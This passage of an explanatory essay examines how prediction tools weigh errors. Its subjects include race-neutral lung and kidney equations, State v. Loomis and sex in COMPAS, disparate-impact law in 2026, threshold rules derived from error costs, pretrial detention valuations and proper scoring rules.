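A lower lung-function score can help or harm a patient, depending on what people do with it. A diagnosis may bring earlier treatment, or needless tests if the lungs are healthy. Disability programs pay more to people with worse lung function. According to projections from national survey data, the race-neutral equations would raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion and lower those to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. Employers in some dangerous trades turn away people with weak lungs, and the same projections suggest the equations would nearly double the share of Black adults whose results would disqualify them from firefighting.

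Surgeons hesitate to remove part of a lung from someone who already breathes poorly. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) cites evidence that lower scores may deter surgeons from offering Black patients operations for lung cancer. Some patients would then lose a chance of a cure, while others would avoid an operation their lungs could not withstand.

The race-neutral equations would have changed lung transplant priority modestly. On the 2020 American waiting list, they would have moved Asian and Black candidates up by an average of 21 places, equivalent to about four days of waiting, and Hispanic and White candidates down by about four places. The new allocation score, adopted in 2023, does not use spirometry, though the test still affects which patients doctors refer for a transplant.

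These consequences have slowed the change. The American Thoracic Society, the main professional body for US lung doctors, recommended the race-neutral equations in 2023. Vyas and Levy report that the Department of Veterans Affairs then suspended its move to them, citing a need for more evidence on disability pay and cancer surgery. They also discuss a survey in which about half of 66 clinicians said their laboratories had switched. That may overstate national adoption, because only 29% of those approached replied and most worked at academic hospitals. Of the respondents, 64% supported the change, but only half correctly answered two questions about how it would affect patients' results.

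Some supporters of the switch also want to remedy past harm. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* describes a call to do this for patients who received too little in disability or workers' compensation payments because race-based equations understated their impairment. Whether anyone is owed money depends partly on which equation was right.

### Two tests of accuracy

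No gold standard establishes the level of lung function at which disease begins. Researchers have judged the equations by how closely they predict lung function in healthy people and by how well the resulting scores predict illness, and the two tests produce different results.

Race-specific equations fit measured lung function slightly better. In *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025) built equations with and without race from 3,771 patients with normal results. They compared the two sets using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises each extra input. The equations with race fitted better by at least 10 points, which conventionally counts as very strong evidence. But race accounted for at most 4% of the variation, and including it cut the typical error in predicting Black and White patients' results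 only from 0.36 to 0.33 litres. One of the team's two significance tests found no reliable difference, and they concede that the gain may not matter in practice.

Zavorsky and colleagues also report that race-neutral equations misclassify many patients. But their comparison of the GLI equations used the race-specific version as the benchmark, so every disagreement counted as an error by the race-neutral version. Those error rates measure how often the two equations disagree and cannot show which is right.

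Race brings no clear benefit on the second test. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* examined two groups of smokers and found that race-specific equations had no advantage in modelling breathlessness or damage visible on chest scans. Equations with and without race also rank patients about equally well by their risk of hospital admission, new lung disease and death. But ranking is a crude test, because doctors act at a particular cut-off. Moving the cut-off for Black patients finds more true cases and produces more false alarms, even if the ranking stays the same.

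A more direct approach is to follow the patients whose classification changed when a race-neutral equation replaced a race-specific one. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with records from Massachusetts General Hospital. If the new label is right, Black patients reclassified from normal to abnormal should decline like other patients with abnormal lungs. Their FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.89% for Black patients who were abnormal under both equations and 1.59% for those who were normal under both. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal lost 1.82% a year, close to the 1.97% for White patients who were normal under both.

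Those figures weakly favour the race-neutral equations. Only 110 Black patients had their FEV1 reclassified, none of the differences was statistically significant, and FVC did not follow the same pattern. Vyas and Levy overstate this evidence when they write that reclassified Black patients "exhibit accelerated lung function decline over time".

Wallbanks worries that some patients will lose a diagnosis. He argues that pooling varied populations widens the range of results that count as normal, so the test misses more disease. White patients' results, expressed as a percentage of the predicted value, may rise by up to 15%. In diseases that scar the lungs, spirometry often looks nearly normal even when scans show serious damage, so a rise could hide an illness that doctors would otherwise investigate. He accepts that more Black patients will "quite rightly" get a diagnosis, but asks whether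 fairness is worth having if the test becomes less sensitive for White patients.

In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) agree that guidelines built around the old values need rethinking. They also cite nine publications in which race-neutral approaches matched symptoms, flare-ups, scans or deaths more closely. They do not directly address the harm to White patients that Wallbanks describes. The decline figures from Massachusetts General offer some reassurance about that harm but are too imprecise to rule it out.

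Wallbanks also proposes measuring people's lungs when they are between 20 and 30 and comparing later results with each person's own best. That would make the choice of comparison group much less important, but it would not help the millions of older patients who have no such record, and it could not detect damage done in childhood.

A hospital has a small statistical reason to include race if it wants to describe how much air healthy people now exhale, but on present evidence it has little reason to do so if it wants to find disease. Choosing between these aims is like choosing whether to predict cost or illness.

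### Kidney equations and the wait for a transplant

Kidney function allows a cleaner comparison because laboratories can measure it directly, by tracking how fast the body clears an injected substance. In ordinary care, doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

The multiplier could delay Black patients' access to kidney transplants. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis begin to earn waiting time for a kidney when their estimated function falls to 20 millilitres per minute or less, adjusted for body size. If the estimate was 18 before the multiplier, a White patient qualified immediately. The multiplier raised a Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so they did not qualify until their kidney function fell further.

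In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues published a replacement equation that omits race and checked both equations against direct measurements. The old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black people and 0.5 in everyone else. The new one underestimated it by a median of 3.6 units in Black people and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. The gap between the two groups' median errors therefore grew from 3.2 to 7.5 units.

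Better fit therefore cannot fully justify the new equation. One can defend it on the grounds that missing a failing kidney is worse than a false alarm, or that doctors should not have to classify patients by race to interpret a blood test. The researchers also found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made race-free estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between groups. When a better measurement exists, designers may be able to leave race out without losing accuracy.

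From January 2023, the national transplant network also required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 people had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging about two years. Since kidneys are scarce, each correction also moved other patients down the list.

Veterans Affairs adopted the new kidney equation in 2021, the year it appeared, but has taken a slower approach to lung tests. In a letter about that approach, *Reply to*, its officials List, Au and colleagues (2024) point to significant differences in the data and methods behind the two recommendations.

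### Sex and accuracy in *State v. Loomis*

Courts have had to decide whether accuracy justifies using sex to predict risk. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and his risk scores, including COMPAS. Loomis argued that COMPAS violated his right to due process by taking his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2016 (opinion reproduced in California Courts, 2024).

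The court accepted the state's claim that, because men reoffend more often than women, a tool that ignores sex "will misclassify both genders". Suppose a group has equal numbers of men and women of the same age and record, and police rearrest 40% of the men and 20% of the women. A model that doesn't use sex as an input would predict a 30% chance of rearrest for everyone, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. A court that flags anyone with a predicted chance above 25% would then flag women whose true chance is 20%.

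The court concluded from this that using gender makes the scores more accurate, which helps defendants as well as the justice system. In the example, greater accuracy helps the women but gives the men higher scores, and Loomis was a man. He could accept the statistics and still object that his sentence should not depend on what other men do.

The court also did not know how COMPAS used sex, because its developer kept the method secret. Loomis said the tool treated being male as a risk factor, which would raise his score. The state said it assessed men and women the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. If men have higher raw scores on average, ranking them among men would lower their final scores, much as a race-specific lung equation makes a Black patient's test results look healthier. The accuracy argument supports the use Loomis described but fits the state's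 version less well, since the same final score could then mean a higher chance of reoffending for a man than for a woman. The court upheld the tool's use without deciding which account was correct.

Two features limit the ruling. The court also held that Loomis had failed to prove the judge relied on gender, and Loomis made no claim under the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the US Constitution that bears most directly on classification by sex. He did cite *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had statistics about young men's drinking, but the Court held that "loose-fitting generalities" about groups did not justify the rule. Accuracy might have carried less weight if Loomis had brought an equal protection claim.

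The accuracy argument also applies to race when race improves a model's fit, yet the Public Safety Assessment leaves race out and few people would defend adding it. American constitutional law is stricter about race than about sex, for historical and moral reasons that cannot be derived from tests of predictive accuracy.

### Unequal treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination that matter for prediction models. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention the trait disadvantages one group much more than others without adequate justification. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a power company that required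 diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them.

A practice with an unequal effect can still be lawful under a disparate-impact test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains that in lending, for example, a creditor could defend such a practice if it met a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal practice would have met that need as well. For a prediction model, the equivalent question is whether the developer could have built another model that served the purpose about as well with less harm to one group.

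The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is close to a textbook case of disparate impact. It had no race input but ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients, and a label that would have reduced this disparity was available. A race-specific lung equation, by contrast, uses race as an input, so its designers have to justify the unequal treatment, whatever its effects.

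Correcting one problem can create the other. A hospital that added points for Black patients to close the gap in its score would be treating people differently by race. In the rearrest example, removing sex from the model ends the unequal treatment but flags women whose risk is below the threshold. Removing a trait may also achieve little if other inputs, such as neighbourhood, carry much of the same information.

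But the two duties do not always conflict. Changing the label for the care-management score reduced the disparity without making anyone's score depend on race, although the researchers had to know patients' races to find the problem. Using a trait to test a model is different from using it to score a person, and a rule that discouraged both would make such disparities hard to detect.

### The law at the end of 2026

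In *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order from April 2025, President Trump made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which criticises the order in *Trump's Executive Order*, says the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and pushed them to ask courts to lift earlier settlements.

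Three sets of regulations have changed since:

- **Justice Department, December 2025.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and many police forces. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted the parts of its Title VI regulations that barred methods with a discriminatory effect. It will now pursue only intentional discrimination by the bodies it funds.
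- **Consumer credit, April 2026.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its rules on lending, with effect from July 21. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports.
- **Transportation Department, June 2026.** The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change to its own Title VI regulations.

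The Justice Department argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the old regulations went beyond the statute. *Sandoval* gives this argument considerable support. The department also argues that liability for unequal effects pushes organisations to take race into account to even out results, which the Constitution generally forbids. That argument is weaker for prediction models, because a developer can often reduce a disparity by choosing a better label, without giving anyone a different score because of race.

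The change also matters more because of *Sandoval*, which held that private individuals cannot sue under the Title VI effects regulations. Only the government could enforce them, and the Justice Department has now withdrawn from that role. A patient harmed by a score that ignores race but disadvantages people of her race had few other ways to challenge it under Title VI, and she cannot enforce the regulations in the department's place.

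Neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court upheld it for housing in 2015, so someone who loses a job or an apartment because of a biased model can still bring a disparate impact claim. Such claims are more contested in lending. The CFPB says that the credit statute, unlike the housing one, does not permit them. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, thinks courts may reject that reading.

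None of this legalises unequal treatment. The executive order appeals to the principle of treating people as individuals and not as members of a race, which, if anything, counts against race-specific lung equations. The order gives designers more reason to remove race from the inputs and less reason to examine what the model does afterwards.

The federal Department of Health and Human Services took a different approach in a May 2024 rule on "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both AI models and simple equations. The rule, at section 92.210 of the department's civil rights regulations, forbade discrimination through such tools. It did not ban race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, but from May 2025 it required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that used them, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from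 using those tools.

That duty works well for the old lung and kidney equations, which use race as an explicit input. It works less well for the care-management score, because the duty covers a tool's inputs and the fault in that score was in its label. A hospital searching its tools for race would not have found the score, although a search for age or sex would have. The rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply.

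Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The preamble's examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

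This ban would cover even a model that was equally accurate for every group, because the objection is to suspecting a person for resembling others. Loomis had similarly complained that using COMPAS meant sentencing him on group data. The Wisconsin court answered that a judge may consider the score if it is not the determinative factor, and required a written warning that such scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Similarly, the word "solely" in the European ban means that police may not act on a profile alone. Neither the ruling nor the ban specifies how much the other evidence must contribute before the score stops being the real reason for a decision.

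## Setting the threshold for action

Deciding whether a probability is high enough to act on means judging how bad it would be to act needlessly and how bad it would be to fail to act when needed. A short calculation turns those two judgements into a threshold probability.

### From the costs of two mistakes to a threshold

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient whose probability of being ill is p. Treating a healthy patient (a false alarm) has a loss of c, leaving an ill patient untreated (a missed case) has a loss of 1 − c, and correct decisions have a loss of zero. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so we can choose units in which they add up to 1.

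If the doctor treats, the expected cost is (1 − p)c, because the patient is healthy with probability 1 − p. If she does not treat, it is p(1 − c). Treating is therefore at least as good when

(1 − p)c ≤ p(1 − c)

Multiplying out gives c − pc ≤ p − pc, which simplifies to c ≤ p. The doctor should act when the probability is at least c, so the best threshold t equals c, the harm of a false alarm.

The rule also works in reverse. Anyone who acts at a threshold t is treating one missed case as being as bad as (1 − t)/t false alarms:

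| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one missed case |
|---|---|
| 1.66% | 59 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

The first row comes from a guideline by the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which has recommended that doctors consider a preventive drug for women whose predicted chance of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 1.66%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) uses this example and traces this kind of threshold rule to the medical researchers Pauker and Kassirer, who derived it in 1975. In Pauker and Kassirer's version, the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating an ill one.

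The harm of missing a case is the loss of the benefit that acting would have brought, which may be much smaller than the harm of the illness. Calaveras County, for example, requires phone check-ins from defendants at a threshold somewhere between 32% and 45%, which implies that one missed case is only as bad as one or two needless check-in regimes. That is reasonable if check-ins seldom prevent an arrest, but would be absurd if they reliably did.

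The implied ratio describes the trade-off in a policy, whether or not anyone intended it. An engineer may keep the usual software default of 50% without having a view about false alarms, but patients will bear the same mistakes as if she had judged the two errors equally bad. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. A New Mexico court that relied on the Calaveras percentages and meant to act at 53% would really be acting at about 40%.

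### Net benefit and the choice between two models

The cost ratio also affects which model a hospital should buy. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain a measure called net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after weighting them by the threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose that a model applied to 1,000 patients at a 10% threshold gives 80 true positives and 200 false positives. At this threshold, each false positive counts for a ninth of a true positive, so the net benefit is 80/1,000 − 200/1,000 × 1/9, or about 0.058. Finding 58 ill patients with no false positives would give the same net benefit.

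The next table uses invented numbers to compare this model, A, with a second model, B. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. Both models flag fewer patients at the higher threshold.

| | True / false positives at 10% | Net benefit at 10% | True / false positives at 25% | Net benefit at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80 / 200 | 0.058 | 55 / 90 | 0.025 |
| **Model B** | 70 / 150 | 0.053 | 50 / 45 | 0.035 |
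| **Treat everyone** | 100 / 900 | 0.000 | 100 / 900 | −0.200 |

Model A has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 10%, and model B does at 25%. A clinic that prescribes statins, whose harms are fairly small, might want the lower threshold and so choose A. A surgical team considering a major operation would want a higher threshold and might choose B. If one model had the higher net benefit at every defensible threshold, the clinic and the surgeons could agree on it without agreeing on how to weigh unnecessary treatment against missed cases.

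A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Doctors have reason to use a model only at thresholds where its curve is above both lines. Millard and colleagues warn against comparing heights at different thresholds. The formula always gives a true positive a value of 1, so raising the threshold from 10% to 25% makes each false alarm count as three times as bad. But a hospital might raise its threshold because it thinks missed cases are a third as bad, in which case the two heights would be in different units.

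### How bad is a month in jail?

American courts may jail people before trial to prevent crimes they might commit. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed this when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but it did not explain how to weigh the two interests. A judge who detains everyone with at least a 25% chance of a new arrest treats a preventable arrest as three times as bad as a needless detention.

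Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure the harm that detention causes and the harm it prevents. They read the law as requiring the harm prevented to be greater. They also argue that courts must count the defendant's suffering in full, because the law forbids punishment before trial.

Economists often put harms on a common scale by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but the answers depend on how much money people have. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare jail with crime directly. Stevenson describes the survey in a podcast, UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Participants first listed what would be hard about being in jail or being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and being burgled. Those who chose jail were offered a longer stay, such as a year. Finally, participants stated how much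 time in jail would be as bad as the burglary. They answered similar questions about robbery and serious assault. Participants imagined both harms happening to themselves, because the researchers expected them to discount the suffering of a stranger in jail.

The median participant considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. Answers varied little by race, gender or class, or by whether people had been in jail or been victims of crime.

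These answers imply a threshold. Jail harms everyone it holds, including those who would have committed a crime, so detention is worthwhile only if

probability of the crime × harm of the crime ≥ harm of the jail stay

The threshold is therefore the harm of the jail stay divided by the harm of the crime. (This is the same rule as before, with the harm of a missed case equal to the harm of the crime minus the harm of the stay that would have prevented it.) A month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, so the threshold for jailing someone for a month to prevent one is 100%. A month in jail is also as bad as ten robberies, so even certainty that someone would commit one robbery would not justify it.

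Courts detain people at far lower risks. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS, the score used in the *Loomis* case, that found only a 2.5% chance of a violent rearrest within a month even in the highest-risk group. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence that would lead to an arrest. That would be worthwhile only if being the victim were as bad as 40 months in jail, and the median participant judged a serious assault to be as bad as one month. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that, by this measure, preventing crime almost never justifies pretrial detention. American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day, though some are there because they cannot afford bail or might flee.

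Several steps in this argument are open to question. Arrests undercount crimes, so 2.5% is too low an estimate of offending. But even if police made arrests for only one violent offence in four, the true figure would be about 10%, still a tenth of the threshold. The survey did not cover killings or rapes, which most people would surely consider far worse than a month in jail, so it does not show what threshold should apply to a defendant who has made a credible threat to kill. It also leaves out harm to anyone else. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge this limit in *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest article written with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, who had independently developed the same method to study sentencing. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer an attack to avoid prison, but Stevenson and Mayson found no such difference. Anyone who uses these surveys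 to set a threshold must also choose whose answers count.

The most serious objections are moral. Some people think that the state may never jail a responsible adult for a crime she has not committed, however likely she is to commit it, so no threshold is high enough. Others think that a defendant's suffering counts for less than a victim's, because there is already evidence against the defendant. Stevenson and Mayson find this second view hard to dismiss but also hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. If a court accepted the median answers and used this argument to justify a month in jail at a 2.5% risk, it would have to count the defendant's suffering at a fortieth of the victim's.

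### The thresholds judges use

Judges rarely state a threshold, so researchers have to infer one from their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine*. They describe the choice of a threshold as normative and interpret some of the disagreement between judges as a preference for different errors, with strict judges accepting more needless detention than lenient ones in order to prevent more crime.

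If that were the only difference, a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the next riskiest people. A study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found instead that the stricter judges' extra detentions came from all levels of predicted risk. Judges also released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Some judges may have had information that the model lacked, but the researchers' tests suggest that many of these decisions were mistakes about risk, which no view about liberty and safety would justify.

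In the researchers' simulations, replacing the judges' choices with a consistent ranking by risk could cut pretrial failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut detention by up to 41.9%. A court using the ranking would still have to choose a threshold to decide how much to reduce each.

A written threshold may also have little effect on judges' decisions. In a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them about 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates for new offences did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendations.

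Judges also have personal reasons to fear one error more than the other. A judge may face hostile press coverage or even lose her job if someone she releases commits a serious crime, as Stevenson points out in the UVA Law podcast. If she jails someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody can observe the mistake. A judge who protects herself will therefore detain at a lower threshold than she would if she weighed only the harms to defendants and victims.

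### One threshold for everyone

Medical guidelines usually apply a single threshold to all patients. Dominitz and Manski criticise this because the harms of treatment and of illness vary between people. Surgery may harm a frail patient more than a robust one, so the same 20% risk of illness could justify operating on the robust patient but not the frail one.

They calculated how much this can matter, using an invented example with four equally large groups of patients. Treatment always removed the illness, but its side effects differed so much that the ideal thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. The researchers measured the loss in welfare compared with the best decision for each group, on a scale where untreated illness is 0 and perfect health is 1, and found the largest average loss possible under any pattern of risk. This was 0.28 with a perfectly accurate model and the best single threshold,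 but 0.20 with no model and a fixed choice for each group based only on the side effects. In the worst case, accurate predictions with a single threshold were therefore worse than no predictions. The example is extreme, and an average loss across plausible cases would be a less severe test, but it shows that better predictions can't compensate for ignoring differences in what patients stand to lose.

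Dominitz and Manski also examine the common arrangement in which a researcher builds the model and someone else later chooses the threshold. This works well if the model is correct, because the user can choose the right threshold however harmful each kind of error is. But the best threshold for a flawed model may depend on its flaws. In another of their examples, risk never falls from one of four groups to the next, but the model gives everyone the same average probability. A threshold of 50%, which would be right for a correct model, could lead to a loss of up to 0.25. Using thresholds of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for the four groups reduced the largest possible loss to 0.08, because they made up for differences in risk that the model had missed. A user can make that correction only if the developer explains where the model goes wrong.

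Sometimes capacity determines the threshold, without anyone weighing false positives against false negatives. The 97th-percentile cut-off for the care-management program, for example, reflected a shortage of places. Such a cut-off still implies a relative weighting of the two errors, which changes whenever the hospital adds or removes places.

### A cost ratio stated openly

A study of kidney transplants gives an example of stating the ratio first. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. The rules require organisations to offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. An organisation can offer a kidney out of order to place it faster, but this bypasses patients with higher priority. Earlier research has also found socioeconomic differences among those who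 receive such kidneys.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order at 1, and the penalty for needlessly taking an easily placed one out of that order at β, a value users can change. The best policy keeps a kidney in order if its probability of early acceptance is at least 1/(1 + β).

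For most of their results, the researchers set β at 0.5, which makes a kidney at risk of being wasted count twice as much as an unfair bypass and puts the threshold at about 67%. Fewer kidneys would be allocated out of order if β were 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%, and more would be if β were 0.25, which raises it to 80%.

At the setting of 0.5, excluding the lowest-quality kidneys, the most accurate model identified 66.7% of the hard-to-place kidneys and needlessly diverted 13.7% of the others. Pollack and colleagues also plot how these two percentages change with β, so a transplant official can see what each value would mean for patients. A kidney that nobody accepts within 100 offers may still be accepted later, so a cost of 1 represents a risk of waste, not a certain loss.

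A second system in the study handles uncertainty in the predictions. It recommends an action only if that action would be best across the full range of probabilities consistent with the evidence, and defers other cases to a human or a more complex model. With β at 0.5, it deferred 6.5% of kidneys. β also affects which kidneys are deferred, because the system defers a case only when its range of probabilities crosses the threshold.

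Because the researchers state the number, a patient group that thinks fairness deserves more weight can object to it and see what effect a different number would have.

### Who should choose the number

Developers know most about a model's faults but often do not know who will use it or what treatment will follow. They also have no special authority to decide how much a needless operation or a night in jail matters. They can help most by reporting how a model performs across a range of thresholds and warning users where its probabilities are unreliable.

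In much of medicine, the same patient bears the harm from both kinds of error. A woman deciding whether to take a drug to prevent cancer will suffer the side effects if she takes it needlessly and the cancer if she wrongly declines it. She has a strong claim to choose her own threshold, with a doctor to explain the odds. If she dreads the side effects, she might reasonably wait until her risk reaches 5%, which implies that she considers one missed case as bad as 19 false alarms. A national guideline can be a starting point for her conversation with the doctor, but it should not replace it.

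In bail decisions, a mistaken detention harms the defendant and a mistaken release harms a victim, so defendants would prefer a very high risk threshold for detention and potential victims a low one. Judges are more impartial, but they face the lopsided incentives described above, and two judges in the same court may apply different thresholds to similar defendants. This is a reason for a legislature to set at least a minimum risk for detention, specify which kind of crime and what period that risk covers, and defend its choice in public. A judge could still depart from the minimum in a particular case and give reasons.

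Elected legislators also fear being blamed for a visible crime more than for an unnecessary detention, so they might set the number too low. But publishing the number would let opponents challenge it without having to guess what it is. The local teams that choose release conditions for each Public Safety Assessment score include defence lawyers as well as prosecutors, which makes them a compromise. Kidney allocation also sets some patients' interests against others', so the public bodies that write the allocation rules should choose β.

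### Tools that print a label

A well-calibrated tool that outputs only a probability largely leaves the choice of threshold to the user. If it outputs 32%, she can compare that with whatever threshold she thinks is justified. However, the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses suggests that even settling on a probability involves a value judgement.

Many tools report risk as "low", "medium" or "high", and someone must decide where each label begins. In the UVA Law podcast, Stevenson describes how courts connect the labels to decisions: release for low risk, cash bail or electronic monitoring for moderate risk, and detention for high risk. In such a system, whoever sets the cutoff between moderate and high risk also sets the threshold for detention. The word "high" can also mislead, since it may mean only that a person's risk is higher than other defendants'. A judge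 might think differently about a "high-risk" defendant after learning that the chance of a violent rearrest within a month is 2.5%.

Some medical tools report only the most likely diagnosis. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient with chest pain. The model assigns a 52% probability to acid reflux and a combined 30% to a heart attack or similar blockage, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. Weighting each possible cause by its danger gives a 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. If the tool reports only "reflux", an insurer's software might use the 0.1% risk for patients who really have reflux and deny coverage for a scan.

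Reporting the most likely label is the best policy only if every wrong label is equally bad. With two possible labels, this means using a 50% threshold, so a tool choosing between "reflux" and "heart attack" would report "reflux" for a patient with a 45% chance of a heart attack. Few doctors would send that patient home, but a doctor who sees only the label cannot apply her own threshold.

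## How the measure of accuracy weighs different errors

To train a prediction model and compare it with other models, engineers need a number that adds up its errors, and that number depends on how heavily each error counts. This is true even when the model outputs only probabilities and its users weigh false alarms against missed cases by choosing the threshold.

### Accuracy and equal costs

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. Anyone who compares models by accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case as one mistake each. The threshold rule gave a false alarm a loss of c and a missed case a loss of 1 − c, so accuracy is the special case in which c is 1/2:

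accuracy = 1 − 2 × (average loss when c = 1/2)

In the New Mexico figures, a court that flags everyone with a score of 4 or more classifies 688 of 1,000 people correctly. A court that flags nobody classifies 805 correctly, so it is more accurate, even though it ignores the score and misses all 195 people whom police later arrest. Flagging catches 106 of those people but also produces 223 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed arrest is more than 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, but accuracy gives the two errors equal weight.

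In *Measuring classifier performance*, the statistician David Hand (2009) writes that people treat different errors as equally bad for convenience, and that this assumption is almost certainly wrong for their particular problem. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give the example of prostate cancer screening. A missed cancer can kill, and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. If the harm of a missed cancer is death minus the side effect that treatment would have caused, then treating the two errors as equally bad implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

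Accuracy also ignores how far a probability lies from the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probabilities into one. Given 30% and 80%, the formulas return values from 55% to 86%. Four of them always give results on the same side of 50% as each other, so they have the same accuracy at that threshold. In a simulation of a system that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer, these four did equally well at a threshold of 50%, but at 20% two of them had higher losses than necessary (for example, 0.182 when the lowest achievable loss was 0.165).

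### Scoring the probabilities themselves

The usual remedy is to score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a loss function under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probability. Some natural measures are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, and the true probability is 30%. Reporting 30% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while reporting 0% gives 0.30, so the measure favours the overconfident forecast. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 measures, concludes that accuracy and similar measures are also improper when the clinically relevant threshold for acting on a prediction is something other than 50% or the base rate.

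The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score, which is the squared error used earlier to explain training, and log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what happened. They differ most when a model is confident and wrong. If a model gives a 99% probability to an event that does not occur, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit.

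These rules include no explicit threshold, but *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) proves that every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses at all thresholds. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the idea with a forecast of rain. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive to work or accept a bet, and each decision has its own threshold. She can value the forecast now by averaging her losses across the decisions she might face.

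Let q be the predicted probability, and let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Let L_c(q, y) be the loss, on the same scale as before, of a user who acts if q is at least c.

Apart from technical conditions and terms that do not depend on the prediction, every proper scoring rule S then has the form

S(q, y) = ∫₀¹ L_c(q, y) w(c) dc

where w(c) is the weight on threshold c and is never negative. Any such choice of weights also gives a proper rule. One proper rule differs from another only in its weights.

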